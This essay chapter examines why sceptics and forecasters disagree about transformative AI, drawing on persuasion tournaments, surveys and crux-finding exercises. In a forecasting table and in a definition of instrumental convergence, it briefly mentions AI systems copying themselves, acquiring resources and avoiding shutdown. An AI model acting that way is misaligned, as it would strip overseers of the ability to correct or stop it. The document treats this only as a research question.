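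Finally, people's interests affect what they predict even when they are trying to be accurate. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues reported an experiment based on a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, in which the plaintiff was suing for about $100,000. Students playing the two sides read the same file and predicted what the judge had awarded, with a small payment for accuracy. The plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,600 higher than the defendants'. When other students learned their side only after reading the file, the gap was less than half as large. Knowing their side in advance had apparently changed how the first group read the evidence.

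Some people on both sides of the debate about transformative AI know which answer would suit them before they read the evidence. Investors will pay more for a founder's AI company if transformative AI is near, and a safety researcher's funding may depend on it too. A critic may have built a career on calling AI overhyped, and a scholar may not welcome a machine that does her work. They can all say what they stand to gain, and the rest of us can look for people whose income doesn't depend on the answer.

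### Evidence about AI itself

None of these experiments on growth, conservatism, smoke, biased assimilation, motivated reasoning, group loyalty, false alarms, vivid stories, self-importance, group discussion or lawsuits asked people about an AI timeline. Selection into like-minded groups has the most direct support from AI surveys, but *Futures with Digital Minds* suggests it only as one possible explanation. Other experiments have presented people with arguments about AI, but they are better evidence of what changes people's minds than of why people were dismissive in the first place.

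Surveys can show who is sceptical. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed a random sample of Swedish adults in 2024. Of the 1,026 who replied, only 28.4% expected AI ever to do all types of jobs as well as humans. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* cites a small 2024 survey in which 63% of AI researchers expected AGI within 20 years. The researchers may know more, or people who expect a lot from AI may be more likely to become AI researchers. The two surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

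Fors Connolly and colleagues also sorted people by their answers to five questions about AI's effects. About 11% formed a sceptical group that mostly expected neither great benefits nor great harm. Only a third of this group expected even major medical breakthroughs, compared with 83% of the whole sample. People who rated their knowledge of AI as good had 2.78 times the odds of being in the optimistic group rather than the sceptical one, and people with higher education had 2.56 times the odds. These results don't show that scepticism comes from ignorance, because people who are enthusiastic about AI may read more about it or think they know more. The survey also didn't measure any of the biases described here.

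A forecaster who tells a reader "you only think that because people can't grasp exponentials" is guessing at why he disagrees. She may be right, but she needs to check, and even if she is right, she won't have shown that he is wrong about AI.

### Why the cause of a belief doesn't refute it

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief because of where it came from. C. S. Lewis coined the name "Bulverism" for a common form of it, in which someone assumes that an opponent is wrong and goes straight to explaining what caused the mistake. Forecasters can say that sceptics are afraid of change, and sceptics can reply that forecasters want to be heroes. Both may be right, but neither explanation helps to predict when transformative AI will arrive.

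Suppose Dora says that AGI won't arrive by 2050, and we discover that she would say so whatever the evidence was. Her opinion then has a likelihood ratio of one, as does that of an enthusiast who would say that AI is near regardless. If we had lowered our credence from 30% to 20% because we trusted her, we should return to 30%, but go no higher.

Even this applies only to taking someone's word. If Dora also says that a test contains questions the AI system saw in training, we can check. Her dislike of AI may be why she looked, but it doesn't affect whether the questions are in the training data. Biased people can be useful because they search for flaws that nobody on the other side wants to find.

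### Questions to ask a reader, or oneself

Three questions help to distinguish readers who have a reason for dismissing a forecast from those who are mainly reacting to it, though a conversation can't settle this for certain. Forecasters should be able to answer the same questions.

1. What is your number? "It's all hype" could mean a 1% chance of transformative AI by 2060 or a 30% chance. Someone who says 30% may hardly disagree with the forecaster at all. Some thoughtful people dislike giving probabilities, so she can offer a comparison instead, such as whether it is more or less likely than rolling a six.
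2. What observation would change it? The answer should be something that could happen, and it has to work in both directions. In the earlier example of a test that the forecaster expected an AI system to pass, a pass raised a reader's credence in her view from 5% to 17%. A failure should lower it to 1.3%. If she would celebrate a pass but explain away a failure, she isn't treating it as a test. Nor is a sceptic who agrees to it and then decides after a pass that it never measured anything important.
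3. Would you apply the same rule to a forecast you like? A reader who rejects all forecasts beyond ten years should also reject the forecast that AI will still be an ordinary technology in 2060. A forecaster who accepts a trend line because it has held for six years should be equally impressed by six years of a trend she finds inconvenient.

A reader may answer badly because nobody has asked him before, so it is worth giving him time. If he comes back with "about 2%, because long-range technology forecasts have a poor record, and I would go to 10% if AI systems started running whole research projects without help", he has given a reason others can examine. If he says that nothing could change his mind and he doesn't need a number, the forecaster can stop looking for a better argument, though the reader may still be right about AI.

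## What happened when people were given the arguments

People who say that nothing could change their minds may be wrong about that. A better test is to ask people what they think about advanced AI, give them arguments, and ask again. Several researchers have done this, but mostly with questions about how dangerous AI is, so their results are only indirect evidence of how people respond to arguments about timelines.

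### Four months of paid argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most ambitious attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and 80 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate on short-range questions such as who would win a foreign election. Everyone estimated the chances of several disasters, including the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

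Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the design in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. There were four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts in private.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, experts did the same with other experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts.
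3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other and revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

Participants explained their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash, so participants had a financial incentive to be persuasive.

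At the first stage, the superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.5%, and the AI experts put it at 6%. By the end, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 only because the experts lowered their estimate. The superforecasters also lowered theirs slightly, after months of contact with people whose initial estimate was twelve times as high.

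Karger didn't want to put much weight even on this change. The statistical test that makes it look significant treats the forecasts as independent, although participants had spent months influencing each other. The experts may also have been reacting to the news, since people were paying more attention to AI safety at the time. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. If the most worried experts were the likeliest to leave, the experts' figure could have fallen without anyone changing their mind, unless the comparison covers only the people who stayed.

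The gap could also have halved without either side persuading the other. Suppose both groups saw the same reassuring evidence, twice as probable if AI won't cause extinction as if it will. The experts' estimate would fall from 6% to 3.1% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.25%. The gap in percentage points would shrink by nearly half, but the experts' estimate would still be about twelve times the superforecasters'. In the real tournament, that ratio fell from twelve to eight.

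The institute's announcement reported that few participants, even the most active, changed their minds. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* told a wider audience that the two groups should have been able to converge but didn't. That fairly describes the superforecasters, but it leaves out that the experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI halved.

### Why the two sides stayed apart

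In *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger (2023) called it the most puzzling scientific question to come out of the tournament why rational forecasters didn't converge when they had a financial reason to persuade each other. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfectly rational people must have the same credences if they start with the same prior and their credences are common knowledge between them.

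One answer is that the participants weren't very rational. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions because they wouldn't soon be proved wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. Those participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

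The long-range pattern also has a more innocent explanation. If AI becomes dangerous only once it is very powerful, a worried person should expect little harm at first but a lot of it later. Aumann's theorem also requires a shared prior, and two careful thinkers, MacAskill and Ord, chose priors that differed by a factor of 5,000. In the tournament, people who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give them for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. They may have had a general view of how fragile the world is, which an argument about AI alone would hardly change.

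Some of the debate was poor. Karger recalled experts who based their forecasts on a book by Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. In these exchanges, both sides kept repeating themselves. Discussion worked better when someone pointed out a fact that another person had forgotten, which sometimes led that person to revise a forecast.

Participants who commented on the institute's announcement blamed the format. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast, then waited what felt like more than a week for feedback and forgot most of the reasoning in the meantime. This person had a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous. Another participant often changed their mind in conversation but couldn't remember ever doing so in a comment thread. A better format may not be enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration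 on AI risk* describes a more closely guided debate that also produced little agreement.

The superforecasters also had some reason not to defer to the tournament's experts, who didn't come from the kind of mature field that Karnofsky's sceptic was waiting for. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A superforecaster could reasonably suspect that some of the experts had picked up their worry from each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later found that superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress on several tests by even more than the experts had, but nobody could have known that during the debate.

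The tournament also missed the most dismissive people. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were just wrong and didn't expect to enjoy it. They are probably closer to the reader Karnofsky had in mind than the participants, who spent four months discussing extinction.

### A list of numbers that did move people

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, who put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 2%. It then showed the same people the true probabilities of eight or ten other events, some of them very unlikely. Their median estimate dropped to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

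No argument in the tournament had anything like this effect, but these people probably hadn't changed their minds about AI. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the new lowest. They may have meant "very unlikely" all along and used the smallest number that seemed natural. Karger gives a similar example from an interview with Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan said she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction, then put the chance at about 15%.

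An institute employee thought that experts and superforecasters would be less sensitive to the list, because they had already thought the question through or had more practice with probabilities. Nobody had tested this when Karger gave the interview. Until somebody does, a drop from 6% to 3% could reflect a change in how people use small numbers as well as in what they believe.

### A few minutes of reading

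Before the tournament, in March 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers, presented the standard arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence, and asked for their reactions. Gates noted that the researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to anything philosophical. In 2024, AI Impacts, a group known for large surveys of AI researchers, published ten arguments for the same conclusion and invited readers to say which they found compelling. Both projects were about the dangers of AI, and they are better evidence of which arguments people like than of which arguments change their minds.

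In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) measured both. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Field wrote the statements by transcribing 42 of Gates's interviews, extracting the objections with the language model Claude, and rewording the top nine. A typical statement was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

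Only one statement was about dates, and 42% agreed with it at the start: "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". People's answers also depended on how much they worried, so two people who both expected AGI in 2050 could answer differently.

A computer then gave each participant one of four short texts at random:

- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarises the fear that AI's goals won't match ours
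- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning that is mostly about other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a *WIRED* news story about preventing malicious uses of AI, which served as the comparison because it didn't mention AGI or extinction.

Eighty-seven people finished the reading. When they rated the statements again, they seemed slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing, but the ratings changed by similar amounts whichever text people had read.

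Field split 87 people between four texts, so each text had only about 22 readers. If a person's ratings before and after reading had a correlation of 0.8, the survey would have a four in five chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if one moved people about 0.6 of a point further than the other, which is a lot for a five-minute reading. It would have the same chance of detecting a change of about a quarter of a point shared by all 87 people. So the survey is decent evidence against a large general shift, but weak evidence about which text works best. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and researchers with no patience for the subject were presumably less likely to reply.

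#### The objections people wrote down

Several participants objected to extrapolating trends. One compared the text they were given to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's use of Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. In this participant's account, Kurzweil extends the trend until a chip has as many transistors as a brain has neurons, then expects the chip to be as intelligent as a human. Another complained that the writer extrapolated "naively from a graph", and argued that if trends predicted the future, this person would be rich from the stock market and Moore's law would eventually give us transistors smaller than physics allows.

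The stock market is a poor comparison. Share prices are hard to predict partly because traders have already acted on any trend they can see, but expecting chips to improve doesn't stop them from improving. The point about tiny transistors is correct, but it only shows that the trend must end some day. A forecast for 2035 needs the trend to last until about then, and many people expected Moore's law to end sooner than it did. Kurzweil's critic has a stronger argument, because transistors may keep improving without a matching rise in machine intelligence.

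Other participants doubted the technology itself. One wrote that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all", and only 27% of all participants agreed that existing methods could produce AGI. These reasons can be examined, so many of the people the texts did not persuade were disagreeing with the argument rather than dismissing it.

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with research on AI safety. Only 21% of participants had a fair knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term were less likely to think that others overstate the risks. But the correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation in answers), and people who are already worried have more reason to learn the term. Field's experiment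 offers the theory little support, since the sceptics barely changed their views after reading about the risks, though five minutes of reading gives people little familiarity with the research.

### An hour in a lecture hall

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for instance that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

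In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the survey answers 89 people gave before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carry on largely unimpeded. It didn't mention a date. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers calculated averages from the midpoints.

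The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people gave higher answers, six gave lower ones, and 54 stayed in the same range. The result depended strongly on how much they had already heard about the subject. One person had heard nothing, and the rest divided as follows.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
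| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved up after the event, and so did people who had already heard a great deal, though only slightly. The self-described experts were the only group that didn't. There were just ten of them, and two went down, which could easily be chance.

The researchers suggest that experts could make better use of Kestin's counterarguments. Another explanation is that the experts had already heard the arguments. Once a person has taken an argument into account, hearing it again should not change their view further, however good it is. An expert may be unmoved by a talk without being stubborn, either because the same argument persuaded them ten years ago or because they rejected it then for good reasons.

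The newcomers' reaction can also be read in two ways. They had the most to learn, so it was reasonable for them to change the most. But they were also the least able to notice a flaw in the arguments, and they had spent an hour listening mainly to an experienced advocate. Their confidence in their answers rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than in any other group, but this doesn't show that they were right, since Alexander felt just as sure after reading Velikovsky.

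There was no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The paper reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which compares the hypothesis that best fits the answers with the hypothesis that people were equally likely to raise or lower their answers. The ratio is good evidence that the answers went up, but it doesn't measure how strong Soares's case was.

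This audience also took AI risk seriously from the start, since people who find the subject absurd rarely attend an evening talk about it. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording.

### Being told a date

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closer to testing timeline forecasts. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises their experiment with 2,440 American adults. Some were in a control group, and the others read that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, with the date chosen at random.

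People who read about an earlier date were generally no more worried about losing jobs than people who read about a later one, even when the dates were 34 years apart. They were also no more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups given a date, taken together, were more concerned about unemployment than the control group but had the same views on policy.

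UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* concludes that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn", but the experiment allows other interpretations. Participants may not have believed the date. The survey took place in March 2024, when a stranger's claim that AI would take people's jobs by 2026 deserved a good deal of doubt, and a short description gave them little reason to overcome it. Or they may have believed the date without thinking that it changed what the government should do, since someone who dislikes a universal basic income may dislike it in both 2026 and 2060. The experiment varied the date people were given but did not give them good arguments for an early one.

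### How people react to arguments about other subjects

In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion made some conservatives believe it more strongly. This became known as the backfire effect, and psychologists once used it to explain why some readers don't change their minds. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested for it in experiments with over 10,000 people and 52 political topics, and reported in 2019 that they had found almost no sign of it. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts reflected badly on their own side.

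Given that record, the superforecasters' small drop from 0.5% to 0.38% is poor evidence that the experts' arguments backfired. Nobody knows what the superforecasters would have said in October 2022 if they had spent the summer discussing something else.

Coppock, whose experiments with Guess found much the same, also ran a 2018 study with Emily Ekins and David Kirby in which people read newspaper opinion pieces on subjects such as taxes and climate policy. Their views shifted by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect was still there a month later. Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction by similar amounts. Half a point on that scale equals a third of a point on Field's, so Field would probably not have detected a difference of that size between two texts.

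If people usually react this way, a debate can change everyone's forecast without bringing the forecasts closer together. Anna and Ben both tripled their odds but still ended up at 25% and 3%, so each could think the other hadn't listened. The tournament's organisers mainly looked for convergence, which is a sensible goal for a debate but a poor measure of whether individual participants responded to it.

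Conversation can change beliefs more than an opinion piece can. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that they had asked over 2,000 Americans, most of whom believed in a conspiracy theory, to explain their reasons to an AI chatbot, which responded to those specific reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A fall of that size would take someone from 80% sure to 64%, the same change that evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 against the theory would justify.

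This suggests that people with strange beliefs can be persuaded, but it is less encouraging for forecasters of transformative AI than it looks, because the chatbot had an easier job. It could draw on decades of investigation into Kennedy's murder or the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it was leading people back towards what most experts believe. Forecasters have no such record to cite for 2040, and to a sceptic they may sound more like the conspiracy theorists than like the chatbot.

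### How small the changes were

Converting the results into odds makes it possible to compare people who started at very different levels. The last column gives the likelihood ratio that would produce each group's change. A ratio below one means the group became less worried.

| Group | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 6% | 3% | 0.48 |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 0.5% | 0.38% | 0.76 |
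| Harvard audience | 50.5% | 56.9% | 1.3 |

The ratio was higher for the Harvard newcomers. Kestin and Soares found that people started from similar levels however familiar they were with the subject, so a rise of 12 points from about 50% would be a ratio of roughly 1.6. MacAskill's rough figure for a single trial that just reaches statistical significance was three. An hour with a practised speaker therefore had a smaller effect than that, even on the people he impressed most. This might reassure readers who fear that any clever talker could easily win them over, as well as people who think an informal argument deserves less weight than an experiment.

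Changes this small are easy to miss in the people Karnofsky was worried about. Suppose a sceptic gives some claim about AI a 1% chance and, after hearing an argument, multiplies his odds by 1.6, which raises his estimate to 1.6%. He would still call the claim very unlikely, and a forecaster talking to him would see no difference. The Harvard survey would not have recorded a rise from 1% to 4%, which more than quadruples the odds, because its lowest range covered everything under 5%. Even in the middle of the scale, someone who went from 45% to 58% would have stayed in the same range.

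It isn't clear how long the changes last, because Field and the Harvard researchers repeated their questions immediately. Coppock's readers and Costello's conspiracy believers kept their new views for at least a month or two, so there is no particular reason to expect views about AI to revert right away. But political opinions and old conspiracies may not be a good guide to a subject that is in the news every week.

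Taken literally, the claim that "no argument moves them" is wrong for most of the newcomers at Harvard and possibly for the tournament's AI experts, who moved towards the sceptics. It is roughly right for the superforecasters and Field's researchers, whose answers hardly changed. There is no measurement for people who decline the survey or skip the lecture. None of these figures measures a change in when anyone expects transformative AI. A researcher could measure that by asking sceptics for the probability of transformative AI by 2040, giving half of them the best available case for it and the other half something unrelated, and asking both groups again a month later.

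## Finding evidence that both sides agree would change their minds

None of the people in those experiments had to say beforehand what would change their minds. If a sceptic and a forecaster each say this, they can look for evidence that both would accept instead of repeating arguments that have failed.

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the matter in dispute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, searched for cruxes in four steps:

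1. Everyone gives a credence in the claim they disagree about.
2. They propose questions that events will answer fairly soon.
3. For each question, everyone estimates the chance of a yes, and the credence they would have in the main claim after a yes.
4. The organisers rank the questions by how much the answers would move people, counting likely answers for more than unlikely ones.

The credence after a no follows from the other numbers, so nobody has to estimate it. Suppose Alice gives the main claim a 20% chance. She gives the question a 35% chance of a yes, and a yes would raise her credence in the main claim to 28%. After a no, her credence must be (20% − 0.35 × 28%) ÷ 0.65, or 15.7%. If that looks wrong to her, she should change one of the other numbers.

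The arithmetic also limits how open-minded a confident sceptic can claim to be. Someone who gives a claim a 0.1% chance can't also think he has a one in five chance of soon finding it 1% likely, because that alone would make his current estimate at least 0.2%. The highest chance he can consistently give is one in ten. So a sceptic who expects his estimate to stay about the same may just be consistent.

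A dramatic event can be a poor crux if it is very unlikely to happen. The sceptics in the project said their median estimate of the risk from AI would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate disasters by 2030. But they gave this only a 0.25% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from waiting to see whether it happened.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

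The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023, after its tournament had ended with superforecasters and experts still disagreeing widely. It released a full report in March 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project in 2025. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

The main claim was that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This project too was mainly about danger, although some of its questions were about dates.

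The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. All had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasons well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended or approved them.

The sceptics prepared by reading Karnofsky's essays on the most important century. Over the next eight weeks, the two groups argued on a forum, and every fortnight each participant had a video call with somebody from the other side. Moderators asked them to summarise each other's views and then suggest cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

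The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' odds rose by a fifth and the concerned group's fell by a quarter, so the concerned group moved less than the tournament's experts had. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after GPT-4's release. Only one mentioned something that sounds like a point from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

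### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement:

- The groups hadn't engaged enough, or didn't understand each other's arguments.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things in the longer run.
- They had different views of the world that went well beyond AI.

Critics of the tournament had favoured the explanation that the groups didn't understand each other. To test this, the researchers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' answers largely matched. Both wrote that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical, and that people may manage to control the technology. As reasons for concern, both mentioned rapid progress, the difficulty of making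 AI systems pursue the goals we want, and companies' incentives to be careless.

The researchers took this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. They allowed that understanding an argument may take more than being able to summarise it, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The main points that the concerned group attributed to the sceptics also didn't include the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon. Some concerned participants mentioned doubts about trend lines and extreme growth, but timing divided the groups more than almost anything else.

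### What each group said would move it

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then spent about ten minutes forecasting each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four. The table gives the median answers for five questions about the years up to 2030. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row aren't always exactly consistent.

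| Question | Sceptics' chance of a yes | Sceptics' risk estimate after yes / no | Concerned group's chance of a yes | Concerned group's risk estimate after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
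| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical way to make AI safe | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 25% |

The sceptics wanted evidence of dangerous behaviour in the real world. A theoretical solution to the safety problem would not have reassured them, because the theoretical problem hadn't worried them much. The concerned group cared about both real-world behaviour and theoretical solutions.

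Faster economic growth made no difference to the typical forecast of catastrophe in either group, and progress in mathematics or programming made little. So a forecaster who tells a sceptic about the latest test results may be offering evidence that the sceptic has already said he would ignore. But somebody who doubts that AI will soon automate research, rather than that it will cause a catastrophe, should care a great deal about how well it writes programs.

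Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would be swayed by other superforecasters, and the concerned group by five safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares. Of the nine sceptics who considered the question about the safety researchers, seven said the answer wouldn't change their estimate at all. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so he saw little reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

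Rosenberg and colleagues think people who give this answer are more likely treating a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign that surprising evidence has turned up than conforming. That is sensible up to a point, but if every superforecaster waits for the others to change their minds, good evidence may persuade nobody. A person who gives this answer should also say what she thinks would persuade her colleagues, and use that as the crux.

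### Why a good crux may not narrow the gap

To show how much a participant could typically learn from their best question, the researchers describe two imaginary people. A concerned participant gives the catastrophe a 25% chance and a sceptic gives it 1%. Each thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to their own question will be yes. A yes would lower the concerned participant's estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. For the sceptic, a yes would raise the estimate to 3.37%, and a no would lower it to 0.41%.

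The value of information is the amount of uncertainty that a person expects an answer to remove. The published figures fit the standard measure of uncertainty, entropy, which for a credence of p is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This measure of uncertainty is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone who puts the probability at 50%. The concerned participant's uncertainty is 0.562 now. It would fall to 0.232 after a yes and rise to 0.608 after a no. She gives a yes a 20% chance, so she expects it to average 0.2 × 0.232 + 0.8 × 0.608, or 0.533. Her question would therefore remove about 5% of her uncertainty on average, and the same calculation gives about 9% for the sceptic. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it. At least half the participants in each group had a question that was about as good as this.

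Even when two people consider the same question, the answer can move them in opposite directions. Some concerned participants thought they would be less worried if METR found dangerous abilities by 2030, because somebody would have noticed the danger in time. The same finding would make most sceptics more worried.

The gap between the two is 24 percentage points. A yes would shrink it to about 2.8 points (6.2 − 3.37), and a no would widen it to 29.3. Since a no is four times as likely as a yes, the expected gap is 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3, or 24 points, the same as the current gap.

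The same thing happens with any numbers, provided that both people give the question the same chance of a yes. Call that chance c, and their credences A and B. Then

expected gap = c(A after yes − B after yes) + (1 − c)(A after no − B after no) = A − B

This holds because neither of them can expect the answer to raise or lower their own credence on average. If one of them expected it to lower their credence, they should lower it now. If one of the possible answers would make the sceptic the more worried of the two, the average distance between their credences would grow.

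We should therefore expect a crux to bring people together only if they disagree about how likely the answer is to be yes. The METR question was the best question about 2030 for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The researchers work through one of these pairs, whom they call Blake and Yael.

Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2% and gave METR a 15% chance of finding the dangerous abilities. His estimate would hardly change either way. Yael put the risk at 22.9% and the chance of the finding at 31.5%. Her risk estimate would rise to 30.5% if METR found the abilities and fall to 19.4% if it didn't. The gap between Blake and Yael, now 22.7 points, would therefore widen to about 30.3 with the finding and narrow to about 19.2 without it.

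To average these gaps, the researchers needed a single probability of a yes, so they took the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which gives 22.17%. The expected gap is then about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the log scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use for disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%, hence their headline result that one of the best cruxes would close about 5% of the gap. They also report the reduction as 1.22 percentage points, slightly more than their rounded forecasts imply.

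Yael doesn't expect the gap to shrink, since using her own 31.5% gives an average gap of 22.7 points again. Blake expects it to shrink to 20.9, because he thinks METR will probably find nothing and Yael will lower her estimate. The 5% is a compromise between these two views. If the gap does shrink, it will be almost entirely because Yael changes her estimate.

### Different centuries and different worlds

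Each of the best questions about 2030 explained only 5–10% of the disagreement. The researchers didn't ask how people would react to several surprising answers at once, so a combination might explain more. But the two groups disagreed much more about the distant future.

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would by then outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. A forecaster who spent the eight weeks arguing that such AI would arrive by 2100 would have been defending a claim these sceptics already believed.

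The two groups disagreed about what would happen next. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen. The sceptics expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people and that robots would lag behind software, and they thought society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

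Even their estimates of harm were similar over the next thousand years. The concerned group saw a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe drop in well-being. For the years before 2100, the figures were 35% and 7.6%.

The concerned group gave a median chance of 43% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. Every sceptic thought this less likely than every concerned participant did. Even people in the same group disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 participants thought it would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, and four thought it made no difference.

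The two groups' forecasts rested on different ideas about what is normal. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. Each side was choosing a reference class, and nothing METR could publish by 2030 would show which choice was right. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future.

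### Two groups who expect a similar few years

In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. A year later, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) still treated whether AI is normal as the fundamental question.

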